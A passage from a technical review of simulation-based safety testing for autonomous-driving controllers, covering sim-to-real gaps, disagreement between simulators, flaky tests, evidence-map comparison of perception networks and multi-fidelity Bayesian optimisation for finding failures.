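For a learned controller, g can change during a run, because a network that imitates human drivers corrects errors less well the further it drifts from its training data. Two simulators could then agree closely in most runs but diverge within seconds in the few where one car drifts too far. The runs can also separate abruptly when a planner must make a decision, such as whether to wait for a pedestrian or go first, because a difference of a few centimetres may change its choice.

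In *Mind the Gap!*, an early comparison of simulated and physical driving, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) found that similar steering did not guarantee similar paths. They used a 1:16-scale electric car on an 11 m indoor track and a virtual copy of both. Three kinds of neural network steered from camera images. Each kind was trained once on simulated images and once on real ones, so the controllers compared were not exactly the same. In normal driving, the distributions of steering commands in the simulator and on the track were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the car's position across the lane differed, though negligibly for one of the three networks. The physical car also drove less smoothly. They suggest this may be because its images were noisier and because the simulator left out the delay between a steering command and the car's mechanical response.

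### Why perception reacts to differences that people ignore

A person can still recognise a pedestrian in a slightly artificial picture of a street, but a neural network may respond differently because it computes its output from all the pixel values, including patterns that people ignore.

When an image's pixels change slightly, a network's output shifts by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times a weight. Suppose 100,000 pixels each change by one barely visible brightness step, and the weights are of similar size. If the changes are random, most cancel, and the total effect is about √100,000, or 316, times that of one pixel. If every change pushes the output in the same direction, the total effect is 100,000 times that of one pixel. Adversarial examples are images deliberately altered to line the changes up in this way.

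A simulator's images repeat the same flaws, such as overly clean surfaces or missing camera noise, in frame after frame. These flaws aren't designed to fool the network, but their effect doesn't average out over a run. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that real and synthetic images that look similar can produce different responses inside a network. Measuring visual similarity may therefore miss the differences that affect the network.

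The experiments with the small car show that such errors can go in either direction. Stocco and colleagues altered the camera images during 642 single laps, half simulated and half physical. In most laps they applied one of 19 ordinary corruptions, such as blur or artificial fog, at one of five strengths. In the rest they added an adversarial pattern. A lap counts as failed here if the car left the track, even if it recovered.

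| Change to the images | Failed laps in the simulator | Failed laps on the real track |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 27 of 45 | 38 of 45 |
| Compression, pixelation or distortion | 15 of 45 | 10 of 45 |
| All 19 ordinary corruptions | 197 of 285 | 206 of 285 |
| Adversarial pattern | 32 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The failure totals for ordinary corruptions are almost equal, but the simulator produced too few failures from lighting changes and too many from compression. Its failures were also less severe, with the car leaving the track without recovering in 152 simulated laps and 191 physical ones. The adversarial patterns worked better in the simulator, probably because noise in real images disturbs them. A team that tested only adversarial patterns in simulation would have spent much of its time on failures that the real car doesn't have.

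### Controllers that exploit the simulator

A controller trained by trial and error in a simulator learns whatever earns the most reward there, including behaviour that only works because the simulator is wrong.

A braking controller trained in the coarse simulator might be rewarded for arriving quickly and penalised for collisions. When approaching a stationary pedestrian at 10 m/s, it could learn to start braking 6.5 m away, because the coarse car needs only 6.25 m to stop. The detailed car needs 11.33 m, so with the same controller it would reach the pedestrian at about 7.6 m/s. Similarly, training in a simulator whose tyres never lose grip can favour swerves that no real car could make.

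Testing this controller in the simulator used for training would not expose the problem, because the test would contain the same error. A controller trained in simulation therefore needs at least some tests on a platform that doesn't share the training simulator's errors. Training favors behavior that works where the simulator is too lenient, which leads to missed failures, whereas falsification searches for failures and so tends to produce false alarms where the simulator is too harsh.

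### The same scenarios in two simulators

Two commercial simulators can disagree about even a very simple scene. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested a pedestrian-warning system in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In each simulator, a car drove along a straight road while a pedestrian crossed from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. A scenario counted as unsafe if the system failed to detect the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them.

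The searches produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, of which 229 were unsafe in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. Despite these similar totals, the simulators often gave different verdicts on the same scenario. When the team ran the scenarios again in the other simulator, only 78 of PreScan's 229 unsafe scenarios (34.1%) were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of Pro-SiVIC's 236 (89.8%) were also unsafe in PreScan.

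Most of the disagreement came from differences in how the car and pedestrian moved. Of the 151 scenarios that were unsafe in PreScan but not in Pro-SiVIC, 106 no longer brought the two close enough to count as a near miss. In the other 45, the system detected a pedestrian that it had missed in PreScan. The team also couldn't remove some small differences between the scenes, including the pedestrian's clothes and running style and mountains on the horizon. The only consistent diagnosis was that the system fails at high speed, since every scenario the searches found at 72 km/h or more was unsafe in both simulators.

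Borg and colleagues had no physical reference, so they could measure disagreement between the simulators but could not tell which one was wrong. The search had also selected dangerous scenarios, which are probably more sensitive to small changes than ordinary ones. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that other researchers have also found inconsistent results across simulators.

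One response is to test in more than one simulator and look for agreement. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) introduced "digital siblings", a method that tests a lane-keeping network in two general-purpose simulators and prioritizes failures that occur in both. Together, the two simulators predicted failures in a third, a digital twin of a small physical car, better than either did alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* uses the same idea, on the premise that verdicts on which simulators agree should be more reliable.

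Agreement between simulators helps less when they share errors. If two simulators each miss 20% of real failures and their errors are independent, both miss the same failure only 4% of the time. If both leave out the brake delay, they may miss the same 20%. A tester can reduce false alarms by counting a failure only when both simulators show it, but even with independent errors, this rule finds only 64% of real failures. Under the same assumption, counting a failure when either simulator shows it finds 96% but produces more false alarms.

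### From the simulator to the test track

A physical trial gives a better reference, but the sample is usually small. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests with a full-size car running Apollo, an open-source driving program. They first simulated 1,294 variations of one situation on a virtual copy of the test track, in which the car turns right and a pedestrian hesitates while crossing. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in about 2% of the simulated runs.

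The team chose seven scenarios for the track: two failures, three safe scenarios close to failures, and two safe scenarios whose neighbours were all safe too. They made 23 runs with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Setting up took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half-day. If all eight stayed for the runs, each run took roughly two and a half person-hours, including setup.

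Five of the eight track runs of simulated failures were unsafe, including one collision. One of the 15 track runs of scenarios that had been safe in simulation was unsafe. Treating the runs as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of 24 to 91% for the first rate and 0.2 to 32% for the second.

The second rate is low, but it could still mean many missed failures, because far more scenarios were safe in simulation than unsafe. If both rates held for all 1,294 scenarios, about 16 of the roughly 26 simulated failures would also fail in physical tests, and so would about 85 of the simulated passes. The figure of 85 is probably too high, because the team deliberately picked safe scenarios close to failures. Even so, a tester should use some physical runs to check simulated passes.

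The scenario that was safe in simulation but failed on the track had a simulated minimum distance of 5.85 m, the second largest of the seven, and a minimum distance of 1.94 m in its worst track run. Its simulated margin therefore didn't predict the failure, but its position near failures in the space of scenarios marked it as risky.

Some of the difference came from the track tests. In five runs of one scenario, the minimum distance ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 m, partly because a person had to start the dummy by hand. To separate the causes, Fremont and colleagues measured what happened in four track runs and simulated each one again five times. Averaged over a run, the simulated car's path differed from the real one by about 0.9 to 1.4 m, but repeated simulations differed from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4 m. By a stricter measure based on the worst moment, the real and simulated paths were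 too far apart for a mathematical guarantee from the simulator to apply to the car.

### When repeating a run changes the result

The repeated simulations varied even though the simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Simulators can also add variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel as causes. For example, if two parallel programs finish in a different order, the controller may receive an image one step later. Software engineers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail when nothing has changed.

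In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) repeated random tests in five combinations of simulator and driving software. Between 1% and 74% of tests passed on some runs and failed on others, depending on the combination and the safety property. In one CARLA test, the car avoided a bicycle on the first run and hit it on the second. In another, it drove normally on one run but left the road and crashed into a building on a later one. A modular driving system, which has separate parts for perception and planning, was considerably less flaky than an end-to-end network.

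Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn's *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025) also found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to a summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

Flakiness can look like a simulation gap. If a scenario fails with probability p in each run, two independent runs give different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.3 that is 42%, even if both runs use the same simulator. A team comparing two simulators therefore has to repeat runs on each one first to learn how much disagreement flakiness alone causes.

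Repetition also helps to find failures. At p = 0.1, a single run misses the failure 90% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Amini and colleagues found between 12 and 888 more failures when they repeated each test and kept the worst result, though this required more simulation. Keeping the worst result is sensible for falsification, but it would inflate an estimate of how often failures occur, because a scenario that fails in 1% of runs has a 9.6% chance of failing at least once in ten.

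To reduce the number of repeats, researchers trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run. The classifiers scored between 82 and 96% on F1, a measure that combines the share of flaky tests a classifier finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. More repeats measure the simulator's behaviour more precisely, but they can't correct an error that is present in every run, such as a wrong brake model.

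### Making one part more realistic

Most researchers try to reduce a simulation gap by making the simulator more realistic. In their October 2026 mapping of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 179 (76%) proposed some way to reduce the gap. Almost all the studies reported some kind of measurement, but often not of the verdict or anything close to it. Sensor data or perception was the most common subject, with 107 studies, followed by driving behaviour with 96 and vehicle dynamics with 37. Only 34 studies measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Sixty-one studies used more than one of these four kinds of metric, including nine that used at least three and three that used all four.

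Using several metrics doesn't show that they are connected. To know whether better images improve a test, a researcher would have to show that the image error changes the controller's behaviour and that this change alters the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues couldn't tell from their data how many studies had done this. Their mapping covered only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it may leave out evidence that companies have.

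Improving one component can make verdicts worse, because errors sometimes cancel. A third braking simulator has no delay, but its brakes are too weak, at 4.4 m/s². At 10 m/s its car stops in 11.36 m, almost the same as the detailed simulator's 11.33 m. Correcting the brakes to 6 m/s² without adding the delay reduces the stopping distance to 8.33 m, so the simulator then misses every collision with a pedestrian between 8.33 and 11.33 m away.

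Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared datasets that pair simulated runs with physical ones. These would count all four combinations of pass and fail, and separate routine scenarios from those near the limit. Few researchers could build on such data today, because 80% of the studies in the mapping released no code, data or other material.

### Mechanism parity

Even agreement in paired runs can be misleading. Suppose a braking network detects a pedestrian in both a real image and its simulated copy, but responds to the shape of the body in the real image and to an unnaturally sharp shadow in the simulated one. The verdicts match on a sunny day but may differ under clouds, which soften the shadow.

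*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, November 2026) proposes checking whether a network relies on the same evidence in a real image and its synthetic counterpart, a property called mechanism parity. To find the evidence, a program looks for a small change to the image that shifts the network's output by a set amount, such as 0.1 in the steering value. The pixels it has to change most form an evidence map. The program makes a map for each image, averages each map over a 16 × 16 grid, and takes the mean squared difference between them. A small difference indicates parity. A second version groups each map by object type, which can show, for instance, that the network relies less on poles and more on the sky in the synthetic image.

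To test whether the method reacts when a network uses the wrong evidence, the researchers trained two copies of a steering network. One learned to read the answer from a small patch planted in the corner of each image, and the other learned to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 new images, the outputs of both copies agreed equally well with those of the original network, so comparing outputs alone could not have told the copies apart. The difference between evidence maps was 2.1 times larger for the copy that read the patch, and its map was concentrated on the patch.

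The main experiment made 2,880 comparisons, using 96 pairs of real and synthetic street images, ten image generators and three perception tasks: steering, finding the drivable area and finding lane lines. In 426 comparisons, or 14.8%, the synthetic image scored well on appearance and output agreement but badly on mechanism parity. If the two kinds of score were unrelated, the expected share would be 13.5%. Output agreement therefore gave little information about whether the perception models relied on the same evidence in both images.

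However, "scored well" is relative here, because the study ranked images against each other and most of the generated images were poor copies. One example that counts as a good match for lane lines has an agreement score of only 0.20 out of 1, against an average of 0.12, so it is hardly a case of a right answer for the wrong reason.

The evidence maps are also uncertain. Safaei and colleagues made them with a second method as well, and the two methods ranked the cases similarly for the drivable area (correlation 0.87) but hardly agreed for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The planted-patch test worked only for steering. Safaei and colleagues therefore recommend their approach for picking out suspicious cases for review, and say that a good score is not evidence of safety. The approach is fast enough for that use, taking about a second per evidence map on one graphics card.

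In principle, mechanism parity could help a tester judge whether agreement in the tested scenarios will extend to others. Comparing outcomes alone cannot do this. The study compares single images and does not test closed-loop driving, so it is still unknown whether a mismatch in evidence predicts a later wrong verdict.

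## Searching for failures with one statistical model of several simulators

Searching for failures in the coarse simulator and rerunning them in the detailed one can miss failures that occur only in the detailed one. In the braking example, this search would miss the case of a pedestrian 9 m ahead of a car at 10 m/s, because the car in the coarse simulator stops with 2.75 m to spare. A tester can instead fit one statistical model to the results of both simulators. The model estimates how their margins differ, and the search uses coarse runs to decide where detailed ones are worth making. The usual method is multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation, which extends a search method for a single simulator.

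### Bayesian optimisation with one simulator

Bayesian optimisation looks for the lowest value of a function that takes a long time to compute, in this case the robustness value ρ(e) of a scenario e. After each run, the method fits a surrogate model to all the results so far and uses it to choose the next scenario.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. For every scenario, it gives a bell-shaped probability distribution over the robustness value, with a mean and a standard deviation. It relies on a kernel, a function k(e, e′) that describes how strongly the values of two scenarios vary together. A common choice is the radial basis function kernel:

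k(e, e′) = s² exp(−|e − e′|² / 2ℓ²)

Here s is the standard deviation before any runs, and ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades as the scenarios get further apart.

Suppose the model starts with a prediction of 0 m and a standard deviation of 5 m for every scenario, and a run then gives a margin of −2.33 m. For a second scenario whose correlation with the first is r = 0.5, the mean becomes 0.5 × (−2.33) = −1.17 m, and the standard deviation falls to 5 × √(1 − 0.5²) = 4.33 m. For a very different scenario, r is close to zero and the prediction hardly changes. With many runs, the same calculation takes a matrix form:

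mean(e) = k(e)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance(e) = k(e, e) − k(e)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(e)

The vector y holds the results so far, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of past scenarios, and k(e) holds those between the new scenario and each past one. The term σ² allows for noise, such as variation between runs of a flaky simulator.

An acquisition rule then picks the next scenario. A simple rule picks the one with the lowest predicted mean minus standard deviation. Given one scenario predicted at +1 ± 0.5 m and another at +2 ± 3 m, it picks the second, because −1 is lower than +0.5. The rule therefore tries scenarios that look dangerous and scenarios where the model's predictions are uncertain.

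Entropy search is a more elaborate rule. It computes the probability that each scenario is the worst one. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is 1 bit if two scenarios are equally likely to be the worst and no others can be, and zero if one scenario is certain to be the worst. The rule picks the simulation run with the largest expected reduction in entropy.

### Linking the simulators

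Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, connect the simulators with a simple relation:

detailed value = η × coarse value + gap

The constant η is estimated from the data, and the gap is a second Gaussian process, independent of the first. With more than two simulators, each level has the same relation to the level below it. Statisticians call this an autoregressive model.

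The relation determines how much any two runs reveal about each other. If k꜀ is the kernel for the coarse simulator and k₉ the kernel for the gap, the covariances are:

- k꜀ between two coarse runs
- η k꜀ between a coarse run and a detailed run
- η² k꜀ + k₉ between two detailed runs

Coarse runs provide no information about the gap. Even after a thousand of them, the model's uncertainty about the detailed margin is as large as its uncertainty about the gap, and only detailed runs can reduce that uncertainty. This keeps the search from relying too heavily on the coarse simulator just because it has been run many times.

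In the braking example, the detailed margin equals the coarse margin minus (0.3v + v²/48). This difference changes smoothly with speed, so a few detailed runs at different speeds would reveal most of it. The model still doesn't fit perfectly, because no single η suits both distance and speed. One more metre of distance adds a metre to both margins, which suggests η = 1, but the part of the stopping distance that grows with v² is a third larger in the detailed simulator. The gap has to make up the difference. The gap also isn't independent of the coarse margin, because both depend on speed.

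Sudden jumps are harder to model. If a perception network misses pedestrians only between 14 and 15 m, the detailed margin drops sharply there. A model with a smooth kernel misses the drop unless the search happens to run a scenario in that range, and even then it spreads the drop over neighbouring distances. Shahrooei and colleagues acknowledge in their later work that robustness values are not continuous functions and that a linear link may be too simple for complex systems.

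### Choosing a scenario and a simulator together

The search chooses the scenario e and the simulator i with the largest expected reduction in entropy per unit of cost:

(e, i) = argmax of gainᵢ(e) / λᵢ

Here λᵢ is the cost of a run in simulator i. The gain always refers to the worst scenario in the most detailed simulator, so a coarse run only counts for what it reveals about that. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, give the full procedure. The user supplies the simulators and their relative costs, the range of scenarios, the controller, the safety property and the number of iterations. The program then works as follows:

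1. Run some initial scenarios on every level, with fewer on the more detailed ones, and fit the linked Gaussian processes to the results. Every scenario run on a detailed level also gets a run on the levels below, which gives paired runs.
2. Compute the expected entropy reduction for the candidate scenarios on each level.
3. Divide by cost and pick the best combination of scenario and simulator.
4. Run that scenario in that simulator.
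5. Compute the robustness value of the run.
6. Add the result to the data and update the model.
7. If the value is negative, record a counterexample and the level on which it occurred.
8. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out.

An example uses the two scenarios from the first table of paired runs: a car at 10 m/s with a pedestrian 9 m ahead, and a car at 5 m/s with a pedestrian 4 m ahead. The tester wants to know which has the lower margin in the detailed simulator. Suppose η = 1 and the model starts with a mean of zero for both the coarse margin and the gap. Their standard deviations are 4 m and 3 m, so the detailed margin has a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 m. The correlation between the two scenarios is 0.5 throughout, and a detailed run takes five times as much computation as a coarse one.

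At the start, the two scenarios are equally likely to be the worse one, so the entropy is 1 bit. A detailed run of one scenario would reduce it by 0.125 bits on average, and a coarse run by 0.078 bits. Per unit of compute, the reductions are 0.025 and 0.078 bits, so the search begins with a coarse run. By the same calculation, it then does a coarse run of the other scenario. Repeating the coarse runs would add no information, so the search switches to the detailed simulator. A detailed run of either scenario would be equally informative, and this example assumes the search picks the one with the faster car.

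| Predicted detailed margin | Car at 10 m/s, pedestrian at 9 m | Car at 5 m/s, pedestrian at 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| Before any runs | 0 ± 5 m | 0 ± 5 m |
| After both coarse runs | +2.75 ± 3 m | +2.44 ± 3 m |
| After a detailed run of the faster car | −2.33 m (measured) | −0.10 ± 2.6 m |
| True value | −2.33 m | +0.42 m |

The detailed run is a counterexample, with a gap of −5.08 m. At a correlation of 0.5, the model applies half of that gap to the slower car, which lowers its predicted margin from +2.44 to −0.10 m. The estimated probability that the slower car also hits the pedestrian rises from 21% to 52%. The slower car actually stops just in time, but its coarse margin was much too large, as the model predicted.

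The first choice of simulator depends heavily on relative run time. If a detailed run took only 1.6 times as long as a coarse one, the two would be equally good choices. In the braking test by Sorokin and colleagues, a detailed run took about 1.8 times as long, so under this example's assumptions the coarse simulator would be only slightly better.

### Origins of the method

The method came from controller tuning, where engineers look for a controller's best settings instead of the worst scenario. In *Virtual vs. Real*, Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) searched for the best values of two tuning parameters for a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. They modelled performance on the real machine as simulated performance plus an error, which is the same relation with η fixed at 1. They divided the expected entropy reduction by the running time, which was 1 second for a simulation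 and 30 seconds for a physical experiment. They credit the first Gaussian process model of several information sources to Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000).

Over ten trials, the search needed an average of 2.7 physical experiments and 11.9 simulations. A search using only physical experiments needed an average of 3.5, and in four of its ten trials it failed to find a controller that kept the pole up. The difference in experiments is small, but the combined search found better controllers, with a cost 33% lower on average. It also moved back and forth between simulator and machine, which simulating first and then testing would not allow.

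Researchers at Arizona State University described using multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation for falsification in a 2019 workshop talk, *Falsification of cyber-physical systems through multi-fidelity stochastic optimization*. Their optimiser used simple, fast models to help find failures in models that need more computation. The talk's published abstract gives no results. In 2022, Shahrooei and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to use this approach.

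The 2022 experiments were a limited test of how much computing time the method saves. The coarse simulator added noise to the sensor readings in one version and rounded some variables to two decimal places in the other. Neither change makes a simulation much faster, but Shahrooei and colleagues assumed that a detailed run took five times as long as a coarse one. On three small control problems, the method reduced the number of detailed runs by between 10% and 24% on average, but the savings in computing time depended on the assumed ratio.

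### Results on five test problems

The 2024 study used measured costs instead of assumed ones and added a middle level of fidelity and driving problems. All five problems use simple, widely available simulators. In cart-pole, the controller keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right, and in lunar lander, it lands a spacecraft. In the other three, it drives on a highway, past a merging lane or through a roundabout. The team trained every controller by reinforcement learning on the detailed version.

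A cart-pole scenario has six parameters: the initial position, speed, angle and angular speed, and the mass and length of the pole. The cart must stay within one unit of the centre with its momentum below 1, and the pole must stay within 9 degrees of vertical. The highway and merge scenarios have nine parameters each, mostly the positions and speeds of nearby cars.

| Problem | Main differences in the coarse version | Cost of a detailed run (coarse run = 1) |
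|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Half the pushing force, noisy and less precise sensors, runs a third as long | 20.8 |
| Lunar lander | No wind or turbulence, less precise sensors, runs a quarter as long | 4.5 |
| Highway | 11 updates per second instead of 15, 23 cars instead of 25, noisy sensors | 14.5 |
| Merge | Less aggressive drivers, noisy sensors | 2.6 |
| Roundabout | More considerate drivers | 27.2 |

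Shahrooei and colleagues ran 750 searches of 200 iterations each. They checked the counterexamples from the lower-fidelity simulators in the detailed simulator, then divided the total computation by the number confirmed. The last two columns below show how much less computation each confirmed counterexample took than with Bayesian optimisation on the detailed simulator alone.

| Problem | Share of detailed runs, two levels | Detailed / middle / coarse runs, three levels | Saving, two levels | Saving, three levels |
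|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 23.3% | 23 / 27.4 / 49.6% | 32.4% | 49.5% |
| Lunar lander | 27.2% | 29.3 / 30.6 / 40.1% | 65% | 69% |
| Highway | 10.6% | 8.6 / 18 / 73.4% | 26% | 18% |
| Merge (as printed) | 8.3% | 50 / 31.1 / 18.9% | 2.7% | 58% |
| Roundabout | 12.6% | 14 / 8.9 / 77.1% | 70% | 61% |

The merge figures are probably swapped. In the two-level search, 8.3% of runs were detailed and the rest took 1/2.6 as much computation, so the average run took 0.083 + 0.917/2.6 = 0.44 of the computation of a detailed run. In the three-level search, half the runs were detailed and the middle level took nearly as much computation, which gives 0.83. To save 58%, the three-level search would need to confirm twice as many counterexamples per run as the detailed-only search, but the study reports that the detailed-only search found more. With the figures reversed, the two-level search finds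 about as many per run as the detailed-only search and the three-level search about 14% fewer, which is much more plausible. The study's discussion also describes the computation for the three-level search on the merge problem as approaching that of the detailed-only search.

That discussion includes the same remark about cart-pole, where the three-level search has the larger saving in the printed figures. The evidence that these figures are reversed is mixed, because reversing them would imply that both searches found about equally many counterexamples, but the reported number is higher with three levels.

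For the same number of iterations, the detailed-only search found more real counterexamples than the multi-fidelity searches in every problem except lunar lander, one of the five tested. The multi-fidelity searches used less compute per counterexample because most of their runs used low-fidelity simulators. On the highway problem, an average run in the two-level search took only 17% as much compute as a detailed run, but the search used just 26% less compute per counterexample. It must therefore have confirmed only about 23% as many counterexamples per run as the detailed-only search. Runs that found nothing, or found failures that weren't real, used up most of the compute saved by the low-fidelity runs.

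The savings therefore depend on how much more computation a detailed run takes than a coarse one. Suppose the two-level cart-pole search had the same mix of runs and the same success rate, but a detailed run took only 1.8 times as much computation as a coarse one, as in Sorokin and colleagues' braking test. Each confirmed counterexample would then take about 65% more computation than with the detailed simulator alone. A real search would adapt to the lower ratio by using the detailed simulator more often, so the loss would probably be smaller. Still, a team should measure the ratio for its own simulators before expecting similar savings.

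The study also ran two advanced searches on the detailed simulator alone. TuRBO-1 concentrates on a region around the best scenario so far, and expands or shrinks it depending on success. πBO starts from an expert's guess about where failures lie, here at the edges of the parameter ranges. Both needed more computation to find failures than the multi-fidelity searches, except on highway, where TuRBO-1 needed less than the three-level search. But TuRBO-1 found the most counterexamples of any method on cart-pole, highway and merge, and πBO found the most on lunar lander. A better search on one simulator can therefore also help, and a tester could combine it with a second simulator.

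### What the levels and costs represented

Several of the "fidelity levels" are different environments rather than more or less accurate simulations of the same one. In one case the drivers brake harder and leave smaller gaps at one level than at the other, and in another case the cart receives twice the force. The mathematics works for any two related sources of data, so the experiments still show that the search can transfer information between them. They are weaker evidence that it can do so when a simulator saves time by dropping laser scans or tyre physics, because the gap between that simulator and the full one may be much less regular.

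The measured cost ratios are also hard to interpret. Shahrooei and colleagues multiplied the ratio of running times by the cosine similarity of the trajectories:

λ_detailed / λ_coarse = (t_detailed / t_coarse) × similarity

If a coarse simulator is ten times faster but has a similarity of 0.5, the formula treats it as only five times faster. This makes the search use inaccurate simulators less, although the gap in the model already accounts for inaccuracy. The reported savings therefore don't measure computing time saved. Cosine similarity is also a crude measure because it ignores scale. A simulator that doubles a car's displacement from the starting point at every moment still gets a perfect score of 1.

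Since the similarity can't exceed 1, the coarse roundabout simulation must have run at least 27 times faster than the detailed one. Yet the two levels differed only in how other drivers behaved, which should have little effect on the time to compute a step. On the highway, the differences in update rate and traffic would explain a factor of about 1.5, not 14.5. The coarse runs may have ended earlier, for example in a crash, but the study doesn't explain the ratios.

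The lunar lander ratio of 4.5 is easier to understand, because coarse runs lasted at most 200 steps and detailed ones up to 800. Shortening a run is a fairly safe simplification for an "always" property, because it can miss a later violation but can't create a new one. This may partly explain why the coarse counterexamples were so reliable on this problem.

Counterexamples found in a coarse simulator still need to be confirmed in the detailed one. The share that proved real was higher for the multi-fidelity searches than for searches on the coarser levels alone, by about 26% on cart-pole, 30% on lunar lander and 12% on the highway. Each check requires another detailed run, and it is unclear whether the reported computation includes these runs. In the two-level roundabout search, an average run took 16% as much computation as a detailed one. If one coarse run in five produced a failure, checking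 them all would raise that to 33% and reduce the saving from 70% to about 37%.

Counting counterexamples can also overstate how many different failures were found. Entropy search looks for the single worst scenario, so many of its runs end up close together. Twenty counterexamples may be slight variations on the same failure, which an engineer would fix once.

### When a second simulator helps

More recent work shows more clearly when the approach helps. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) applied a related method at Waymo to 44,911 recorded driving segments, each with 32 simulated continuations. The detailed result was a time-to-collision measure based on all 32 continuations, and the coarse result was the same measure based on five, which took 5/32 of the computation. They counted the worst 1% of segments as near-accidents.

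The search had a budget equal to 50 detailed evaluations. The fitted model then guided the selection of about 2,250 follow-up segments, and the table shows the share of all near-accidents that these segments contained.

| | Random choice of segments | Choice by acquisition rule |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed results only | 37% | 39% |
| Coarse and detailed results | 46% | 51% |

A follow-up sample chosen without any model found 5%. Adding coarse results helped more than choosing segments cleverly. This was a favourable case, though, because the two levels used the same simulator and differed mainly in random noise. A coarse simulator without perception differs systematically from a detailed one, and more runs don't average out that difference.

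The Gaussian process also needs a compact description of the scenario. Sinha and colleagues used neural networks to reduce each segment to 12 numbers. In MFBO-Drive, Osikowicz and colleagues described each scenario with 461 numbers, and a Gaussian process predicted driving scores far less accurately than always predicting the average. They replaced it with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it explained 83% of the variation in scores. Scenarios in which a disturbance changes at every time step can have even more parameters, and reinforcement learning is more commonly used to search them.

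Using several update rates helped MFBO-Drive mostly early in the search. After a sixth of the budget, it was significantly ahead of the search that used only the highest rate. By the halfway point the difference was no longer significant, and both searches ended with equally good results. The 16.8% gain in efficiency is an average over the whole search, so a team that can do many detailed runs may not benefit. Changing the update rate made little difference to 92.5% of the scenarios in a sample of 1,000, but Osikowicz and colleagues found no obvious feature that distinguished the others. If there is no pattern, no model of the gap between rates can predict which scenarios need a detailed run.

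Researchers have continued to work on controller tuning as well as falsification. *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses the autoregressive link to transfer results from simulation to experiments with a vehicle.

The most systematic comparisons come from chemistry, where researchers combine cheap calculations with expensive experiments. *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues, 2024) recommends adding a cheaper source only if it costs less than about a tenth as much as the expensive one and explains more than 80% of the variation in the expensive one's results. In one of the paper's tests, making the cheap source less accurate and raising its cost to half that of the expensive one turned a large saving into a loss. The cost threshold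 is only a rough guide. In the falsification study, lunar lander had one of the largest savings, although its coarse simulator cost 22% as much as the detailed one. The coarse simulators in Sorokin and colleagues' tests cost between about a quarter and just over half as much as the detailed ones.

Overall correlation can also be misleading. In *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of Gaussian process with eleven neural-network surrogates on nine problems. A standard linked Gaussian process performed best on smooth functions of two variables, but Gaussian processes did worst on most of the molecular problems. In a controlled test, they separately varied how well the low- and high-fidelity sources agreed overall and on the ten best candidates. The neural networks' lead over the Gaussian process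 grew as agreement on the top ten fell, and hardly depended on the overall correlation.

Falsification searches for the most dangerous scenarios. Sorokin and colleagues found that their coarse and detailed simulators agreed on most ordinary scenarios and disagreed mainly on dangerous ones. A high correlation over ordinary driving could therefore lead a tester to overestimate how well one simulator predicts the other in dangerous scenarios. Sorokin and colleagues' method predicts whether the two simulators will give the same verdict, without modelling the margin.

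## Adapting failures found in a coarse simulator to a detailed one

A failure found in a coarse simulator may not occur in the detailed one, yet still be close to one that does. Suppose a car at 10 m/s brakes for a pedestrian who is about to cross 6 m ahead, and a failure means the front of the car hits the pedestrian. In the coarse simulator, the car slows to 2 m/s by the time it reaches the crossing point, after 1.0 seconds. The detailed simulator includes a brake delay and weaker brakes, so the car gets there after 0.63 seconds, still moving at 8 m/s. If the pedestrian steps into the lane at 1.0 seconds, the car hits them in the coarse simulator, but in the detailed one the front of the car has already gone past. Replaying the scenario in the detailed simulator would therefore suggest a false alarm. But if the pedestrian steps out 0.37 seconds sooner, the car hits them there at 8 m/s,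 four times its speed in the coarse simulator's collision.

Sorokin and colleagues reran every coarse failure in the detailed simulator, which removes false alarms but also discards near misses like this one. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing and the Backward Algorithm* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) instead uses the coarse failure as a starting point. A program changes it step by step until it also causes a failure in the detailed simulator.

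### Adaptive stress testing

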